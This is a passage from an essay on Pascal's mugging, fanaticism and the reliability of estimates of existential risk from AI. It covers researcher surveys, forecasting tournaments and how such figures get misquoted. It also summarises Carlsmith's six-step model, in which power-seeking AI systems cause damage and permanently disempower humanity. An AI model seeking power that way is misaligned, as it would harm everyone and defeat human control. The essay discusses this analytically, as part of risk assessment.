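The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

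If Pascal made a mistake, it was to give every promise the same probability, whatever its size, before he heard the mugger's offer. If he had thought that each tenfold increase in the prize made the promise at least ten times less likely to be kept, the mugger could have gained nothing by raising the offer.

### Ways out and what they cost

No solution to this problem satisfies everyone, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each one looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

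Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory says that some finite prize is worth giving up any certain good for, however small the chance of winning it. Other philosophers call this fanaticism.
- A timid theory says that at some point a tiny drop in probability matters more than any increase in the prize, however large.
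- A non-transitive theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The obvious way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. If a billion years of happiness is already close to the best possible outcome, neither the devil nor the mugger can offer much more. But it is hard to believe that the value of saving lives has such a limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if it did, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty might be almost worthless, just because many wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

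They also argue against timid theories in general. A timid theory might say that a 9.9% chance of saving lives is never better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, however many lives the 9.9% chance would save. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. Someone changes the machine so that it saves 10,000 when it works, but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further change keeps the chance of failure at 1%, but the machine saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. After a thousand changes, the machine saves nobody when it fails, so the raffle has become a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who thinks each change was an improvement, and accepts transitivity, must prefer the final raffle to the original.

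People can also ignore any probability below a cutoff, an idea that goes back at least to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is well above any sensible cutoff, but each exact way those years could go is far below it. Ignoring all of those would mean ignoring the ten years too. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule so that it ignores only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties, but they still find it implausibly timid.

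A different response is to treat the size of a claim as a reason to doubt it. If probability falls at least as fast as the payoff grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising the stakes. This fits everyday experience, since few people ever have the chance to affect millions of lives. But Yudkowsky worried that a penalty on hypotheses that describe a very large universe might force us to conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop". If the penalty grew without limit, some claims would be so large that no evidence a human could gather would outweigh it, and a sceptic who used such a penalty would also have an immunising strategy.

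Finally, we can accept the conclusion. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should be willing to choose a long shot if the prize is large enough. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper describes a choice between two charities for a £1,500 donation. One would distribute mosquito nets and probably save a life. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers, so that valuable life could continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. Wilkinson thinks that refusing the long shot has worse consequences, because we would have to turn down appealing trade-offs and our choices would sometimes depend on events in ancient Egypt that we can't affect. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) also concludes that nobody can consistently keep all the intuitions that count against the long shot.

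Accepting the conclusion also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, above any certain finite reward, so someone who pays the mugger on principle has to face Pascal's original wager again. Philosophers have not settled the debate. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the arguments of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas, and Wilkinson has since defended part of his in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

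In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel refuses to choose. He argues that formal decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that we can do without it and still be rational, as people did for most of history. That is a reasonable answer to the mugger, but it leaves unclear at what point the theory fails, so a sceptic could declare that it had failed whenever they disliked the result.

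### Adjusting an estimate for its weakness

Holden Karnofsky, whose later forecasts about AI appeared above, thought that many people were miscalculating expected value. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and had met people who believed that preventing human extinction must be the best cause for "any imaginable probability of success". In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), he argued that a rough estimate should count for less than a reliable one, even if both give the same figure.

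He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating website handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. The same formula would give the restaurants 3.97 and 4.70 stars.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to good deeds. Suppose experience suggests that the value of our actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread. Somebody now estimates that an action has the value X, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. The best combined estimate is an average of 0 and X, in which each counts for more the smaller its variance (the square of its standard deviation). This works out as

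adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

For a claim like the mugger's, Karnofsky supposes that the error in the estimate is as large as the estimate itself, so s = X and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). Once X exceeds 1, a larger claim makes the action look less valuable. The last column of the table shows this result, and the other two show what happens if the error grows more slowly or not at all.

| Claimed value X | Adjusted value if s = 1 | Adjusted value if s = √X | Adjusted value if s = X |
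|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the error stays the same, a claim a hundred times larger is still worth a hundred times as much after the adjustment. Karnofsky's result therefore depends on assuming that the error grows as fast as the claim. That is plausible for a claim from a stranger who can name any number, but less so for an estimate based on measurements.

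The result also depends on the choice of a bell curve. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives an action worth 100 a probability of less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, making huge payoffs practically impossible from the start. Karnofsky says that the analysis also works if the *logarithm* of the value follows a bell curve, which makes very large values much less surprising. But if someone claims that an action does a trillion times as much good as a typical one, and experience and the estimate deserve equal weight on the logarithmic scale, the middle of the adjusted range would be a million times as much good as a typical action. Even after that severe cut, the action would look extraordinary, and a larger claim would make it look better still.

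The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust their estimates, but he denied that either kind of curve suits Pascal's mugging. He also pointed out that Karnofsky was objecting to careless calculation, not to expected value itself. Karnofsky replied that most of his argument did not need those curves. One of his points doesn't need them. If people believed that controlling the weather would be enormously valuable, taking the estimate literally would make it hard to justify a costly investigation into whether they could control it at all, even though that research would be the most likely to refute the claim.

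Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, shows that we get much less protection if we allow only for our own mistakes. In a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal knows that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but he can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses about a particular mugger, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher figure, he is about twice as confident as he should be, so he should refuse an offer that seems to promise a 50% profit. But an offer that seems to be worth 100 times what's in his wallet is still worth about 50 times as much after the correction. If he guesses the lower figure, he is far too pessimistic, so he should be keener to pay the muggers who look least honest. Allowing for errors reduces the value of an offer by only a finite amount, so the mugger can always make up for it by offering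 more.

Karnofsky's adjustment reduces estimates that have little support, and people can answer it by finding better evidence. It didn't stop him from taking AI seriously, as his later forecasts show. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the 2011 post, wrote in the comments that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war, but he has since added AI.

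### When caution forbids everything

Many international treaties since the 1980s have included a precautionary principle. Its general sense is that if an activity can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it, even before science has fully established cause and effect (Boyer-Kassem, 2017, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*). This is sensible when the evidence is incomplete but real, because governments that had waited for certainty about every harmful chemical would have acted too late.

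In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined an extreme version he called the catastrophe principle, under which we should take the measure that prevents a catastrophe if an activity could *possibly* cause one, however unlikely it is. Manson objected that the measure might possibly cause a catastrophe too, in which case the principle also rules it out. For example, the principle would require us to ban AI because it might kill everyone, and not to ban it because enforcing a worldwide ban might start a nuclear war. Manson compared this to the many-gods objection, because in both cases the same reasoning supports an opposite conclusion.

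A defender could restrict the catastrophe principle to measures that could not possibly lead to a catastrophe, but it would then hardly ever apply, because almost anything could lead to one. It would be better to require credible evidence of danger instead of a mere possibility. That gives sensible advice, but people then have to compare how likely the dangers of acting and not acting are, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

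### Is AI risk a Pascalian case?

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, April 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow described a panel he had just appeared on in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. According to Doctorow, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's wager again, and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He wrote that people had already spent $1.4 trillion on AI and that Sam Altman wanted trillions more. If that money failed to produce a godlike machine, he argued, enthusiasts could always say that the next trillion would.

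It is a good question for people who promise superintelligence if they are given enough money. Unless they say what result would make them stop, no failure can count against them. But Bengio was asking for precautions, not money to build superintelligence, and wanting AI companies to be more careful doesn't commit him to funding them forever. Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman. If Bengio is that certain, his case for precautions doesn't depend on a tiny probability, though his estimate may be wrong.

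Doctorow's own warnings have a similar weakness. He calls the power of American technology companies an existential risk and says that Donald Trump could order a manufacturer to switch off every tractor in a country. He doesn't say how likely this is. But he also offers a compromise to Bengio, who wants safe, open AI built as an international public good. Doctorow proposes that they first build open alternatives to American software, which he wants for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If a measure is worth taking for other reasons, its supporters don't have to agree about the risk from AI.

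Ozy Brennan takes the opposite view in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%. None of them said that a one-in-a-sextillion chance mattered because the future was so valuable. Brennan's own guess was perhaps 1%, which is about the proportion of people who have red hair, and people routinely plan for chances of that size.

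Brennan is right that high stakes alone don't make an argument Pascalian. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also requires a very small probability. But Brennan's survey shows only that these people *believe* the risk is large. They chose to work on it, often because they already believed that, and Brennan acknowledges the danger of groupthink. If the true risk were one in ten million, an estimate of 10% would be wrong, but an argument based on that estimate still wouldn't be Pascalian, because it wouldn't rely on a tiny probability.

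Brennan then goes too far by saying that we should freely develop only technologies that we know for certain won't cause human extinction. Nobody can be certain of that about any technology. Brennan accepts that even malaria vaccines have some tiny chance of causing extinction, so the rule would restrict them too. The rule is close to the catastrophe principle, and Brennan doesn't need the rule, because a 1% chance of extinction would justify a good deal of regulation.

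A commenter who works in AI safety defended the comparison with Pascal's mugging differently, arguing that even if the risk is large, one person's chance of preventing it is tiny. Suppose that 10,000 people together could reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Each person's share of that reduction is one in a million, but with about eight billion people alive, each would save 8,000 lives on average. The Forum's entry compares such work to voting, where one person rarely changes the result but millions together decide it. The individual chance is small only because many people share the effort. Critics can still examine the claim about what the group achieves, and they may well find that nobody knows whether the work reduces the risk at all.

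The Pascalian claims depend on both an astronomical number of future people and a minute chance of affecting them. If the future could contain a septillion people (10²⁴), a one-in-a-sextillion chance (1 in 10²¹) of saving them counts as saving 1,000 lives. Brennan calls this reasoning silly because nobody can estimate such a probability, and because a similar chance that the action will do enormous harm is just as hard to rule out. The objection matters to longtermists, who hold that influencing the far future should be a leading priority. Another *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper reports that two longtermists, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, regard fanaticism as one of the strongest objections to their view.

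A simple check is to leave future generations out of the calculation. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a measure would remove a tenth of it, the measure would save eight million of the people alive today on average. Deciding whether to adopt it is ordinary risk management, and people can dispute the 1%, the tenth and the cost. Acting on a very small probability can also be ordinary risk management if the estimate is well founded. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and from the asteroids they observe, so a government that pays for telescopes isn't falling for Pascal's mugging.

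It also helps to ask what the proponent would do if the probability turned out to be a thousand times smaller. If they would support exactly the same measures because the future is so valuable, rather than cheaper ones or none, evidence about the probability doesn't affect their decision. Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism about AI, has said that people who worry about extinction should not argue that way. Some people start with a 10% risk and, when challenged, retreat to claiming that even one in a billion would be enough. A sceptic can then fairly ask whether they still believe the 10%, and which measures they would support without it.

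## Where the probabilities come from and how far to trust them

People who put the risk from AI at 10% still need a reason to believe that number. There are no past cases of superintelligent machines to count, the way astronomers can count craters to estimate how often asteroids hit. The figures come instead from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, and calculations that split a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

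### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times. It contacts everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading AI research venues. The first two surveys covered two venues, and the last two covered six. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) the third. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives its main results.

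| Survey | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 after exclusions) | 10% | 10% on the general question |

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of a question at random. The general version is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third has a limit of 100 years. Respondents also divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

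Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher because some people gave very large figures. The choice of average alone can therefore triple the estimated risk. Someone who wants to give every respondent equal weight in an expected-value calculation should use the mean.

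### From a median to a slogan

In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology told an audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The claim spread quickly, often with a comparison to boarding an aeroplane that half its engineers distrusted.

The claim came from the 2022 survey. Harris and Raskin were right that a median of 10% means half of the answers were 10% or more. But only about 160 people answered the version of the question that mentioned loss of control, and the median for the general version was 5%. Harris and Raskin also said "half of AI researchers" without mentioning that five in six of those invited had not replied, and they said "extinction" when the question also covered disempowerment.

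The two medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more likely.

By December 2024 the answers were closer to the slogan. The median on the general question had risen to 10%, and 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions gave 10% or more. But the 10% covers more than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says it is unclear how much of the figure respondents assign to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence it is a small part. People still present the figure as the chance of extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026),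 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the median view as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it".

Others have used the same figure for different predictions. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and then calls 10% within a decade not unreasonable.

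NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts a $100 billion financial loss as catastrophic, so a very expensive accident could qualify.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit |
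| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | The next decade |
| Hinton | 10% | Extinction | A decade |
| Experts reported by NDTV | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards |

Higher personal estimates differ in the same way. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two may disagree by more or less than the difference between their figures.

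Repetition can also make a figure look better supported than it is. Kauk asked 241 language models the general question and got a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have published. Treating their answers as independent opinions would count the same surveys twice.

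### How reliable the surveys are

Nine in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey did not reply. The true share of researchers who would give a figure of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the non-respondents would, to about 95%, if all of them would. The survey's result therefore depends on whether the people who replied resemble the people who didn't. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted that they do, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

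AI Impacts has good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result of its 2023 survey by responding in large numbers. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

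But that last finding is also a reason to trust the 5% less, because these respondents said they had discussed the subject a few times at most. They know how to build AI systems, which is useful, but few have studied how a civilisation might lose control of one. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, perhaps because they understand the danger better or because worried people spend more time on it.

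The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey for which Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, and its median probability for the worst outcome was only 2%. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 56 years earlier than the date for the automation of every job.

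The most extreme case comes from another project. Researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The point about rounding is convincing, but it doesn't explain why a change of format had such a large effect. People with a settled view of the risk should not change their answers so much when the format changes.

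Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". This slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters gave at least 1%, which is all Chappell's argument needed. Smaller polls are just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, some respondents called it low, and others said people know far too little to estimate it.

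Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the AI Impacts survey question promotes the idea of an existential threat. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation. AI Impacts itself calls its forecasts rough estimates, but they are good enough for what it says is their main use, which is to refute the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction.

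### Forecasting panels

Researchers who build AI may be poor forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought them together with people who forecast well. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters spent several months estimating risks, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people who excelled in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or two.

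The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. If both groups had the same facts and heard the same reasons, they presumably still disagreed because they started from different views of how the world usually works. The institute has since studied what evidence would change their minds.

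The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but they earned it on questions unlike this one. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. People who forecast these results better did not have systematically different views on extinction, so the check doesn't show which group is right about that risk.

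The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of its questions, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This should make sceptics more cautious about citing the panel as proof that AI will advance slowly. But forecasters who misjudge how soon AI becomes powerful can still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

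In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg column, published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt available, but its answer to whether AI will kill us all is "nobody knows".

### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, splits one kind of catastrophe into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

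| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
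| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Small changes to the probabilities make a large difference to the result. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could say whether the chance of the third step is 30%, 40% or 50%, so we can't use the calculation to distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 12%. Readers can still use it to find where they disagree. A sceptic who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the third figure and keep the others.

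Yudkowsky thinks that splitting a claim in this way biases the result downwards, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived four stages would have been much stronger than Trump looked in August, so his chances at the fifth should have been well above 50%. Forecasters easily forget to adjust for this. They also hesitate to give any step a figure close to 100%, and they may leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's chain, for example, does not include people using AI to build a biological weapon.

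One nomination proves little, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Good evidence also shows that people make the opposite mistake. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A detailed story can seem more likely than one of its own parts, and stories about AI taking over are often detailed. Splitting such a story into steps corrects for this.

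A forecaster can check for bias by breaking the opposite outcome into steps too. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers find a way to control superintelligence, every leading company adopts it, governments enforce it, nobody steals a dangerous model, and the method keeps working as AI improves. If each step has a 65% chance given the earlier ones, humanity has a 12% chance of surviving. That implies an 88% risk, which contradicts an estimate of 5%. The forecaster then has to decide which steps are necessary and which could fail without disaster, and this is usually more informative than either product.

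### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to support a probability and thought none of them works for existential risk from AI.

An insurer can use the records of similar drivers to estimate the chance that a driver will crash. These drivers form a reference class, a group of cases similar enough to base an estimate on. AI-caused extinction has no obvious reference class. Alexander's choice between past inventions and past human species shows how much the estimate depends on which cases people pick.

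When there are no past cases to go on, forecasters can sometimes use a well-tested theory instead, as they use physics to predict the path of an asteroid. No such theory describes how a superintelligent machine would behave or how people would respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more rigorous than it is.

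Forecasters' records, which people sometimes cite in defence of personal judgement, are weak evidence of how well they judge rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, there was a 37% chance of this result. If the true chance was 1 in 10,000 each time, there was a 99% chance of it. The likelihood ratio is only 2.7, so we can hardly tell from the record whether the forecaster exaggerated the danger a hundredfold. Even with 1% forecasts that were all correct, it would take about 300 of them for the chance of seeing no disasters to fall below 5%. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have the further problem that nobody would be alive to score them if they came true.

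These objections also apply to low figures. A superforecaster who says 0.38% has no better reference class than an expert who says 3%, and neither does a sceptic who says "practically zero".

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on an unstated one. AI Impacts describes policy decisions as "big bets on guesses about the future", and would rather hear the guesses of many informed people than leave the guessing to officials who don't admit to it. Suppose a government accepts the earlier figures for a cheap measure that halves the risk, but still turns the measure down. By the threshold formula, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%.

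The reply is sound, but it shows less than people often think. The government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, not whether it is 3% or 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a view about who has the burden of proof in a democracy, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

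### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation can rest on a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what this means for very small risks. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound, with a correct theory, a suitable model and no errors in the calculation. X can happen when A is true or when A is false, but not both, so

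P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The probability that both are true is the probability of A multiplied by P(X|A), and the same goes for "not A". This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose that scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their figure is P(X|A), the risk if their argument is sound. Now suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

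P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would hardly change if the scientists had calculated a risk of one in a trillion instead. They would do better to have others check the argument or to find an independent argument for the same conclusion.

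Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

However, a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger. It only returns us to what we would have believed without the argument. If we would have put the risk at one in a million rather than one in 1,000, the total in the example would be about two in a billion. Anyone who uses the formula to raise an alarm therefore has to justify their value for P(X|not A) as well.

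Applied to AI, the formula limits confidence on both sides. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that today's methods can never produce a dangerous machine, and thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound. If the sceptic is 80% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 5% without it, the total is

0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1%

Suppose a proponent argues that superintelligence is 99% certain to kill everyone. A reader who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, should put it at about 50%. If the same reader thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being sound, they should put the risk at about 12%.

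Doubt about an argument can raise a very low probability by a much larger factor than it lowers a high one. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong can multiply a tiny risk a thousandfold, but it would barely reduce the 99% estimate. Lowering that estimate substantially takes much more doubt. Arguments about machines that nobody has built, with no settled theory behind them, do deserve a good deal more doubt than a calculation in particle physics.

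### Ranges instead of single numbers

If we cannot tell from the evidence whether a probability is 2% or 12%, we can give a range instead of a single figure. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Someone with an imprecise probability of 1–25% thinks that any figure in that range is compatible with the evidence, and does not treat the midpoint as a best guess.

A range of probabilities can still lead to a decision. The table uses 1–25%, which covers the middle half of the answers in the December 2024 survey. It again assumes that the loss would be 1,000 units and that the measures would halve the risk.

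| Cost of the measure | Worth its cost if the risk exceeds | Decision for a risk of 1–25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Take it |
| 50 | 10% | The range doesn't settle it |
| 200 | 40% | Refuse it |

Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 3% or 20% can therefore still agree about the first and last measures. They only need to settle their disagreement to decide on the measure that costs 50.

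When the range doesn't settle the decision, people need another rule. One option is to judge each choice by the figure in the range that makes it look worst. Here that means deciding as though the risk were 25%, so they would pay for the measure that costs 50. But then the highest risk estimate alone determines the decision, and anyone could change the decision by adding a higher one to the range.

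Another option is to allow any choice that some figure in the range supports, but the philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 that this can go wrong. Suppose you are offered two bets. On the first, you win $15 if an event happens and lose $10 if it doesn't. On the second, you win $15 if it doesn't happen and lose $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your range for the event is 10–80%, the rule lets you refuse both, because the first bet is unfavourable at any probability below 40% and the second at any probability above 60%. You would then miss a guaranteed profit. Elga concluded that people should use single numbers. Defenders of ranges can answer that people should judge the two bets together, though in real life choices often come one at a time.

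The ends of a range need reasons too, since an invented range is no better than an invented number. Someone who claims total ignorance might choose everything between 0% and 100%, but then no amount of evidence could narrow the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise a probability of 1% to 91%, but it would raise one in a billion only to one in a million, and the range includes smaller probabilities still. People who say nobody can know anything about the risk from AI can therefore keep saying so whatever happens, unless they rule out some probabilities at the start.

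## Theories that fit every observation

In Vienna around 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper noticed that followers of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler could explain anything a person did. He later illustrated this with two imaginary men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had redirected his urges to a noble end. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought the theories' ability to fit every case was a weakness, although it impressed their admirers, because if a theory fits whatever people do, nothing they do can support it.

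Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a definite amount, and astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. If they had found none, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable. He meant this as a way to tell science from other kinds of thinking, and he accepted that an unfalsifiable statement could be true.

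### Why one failed prediction rarely settles the matter

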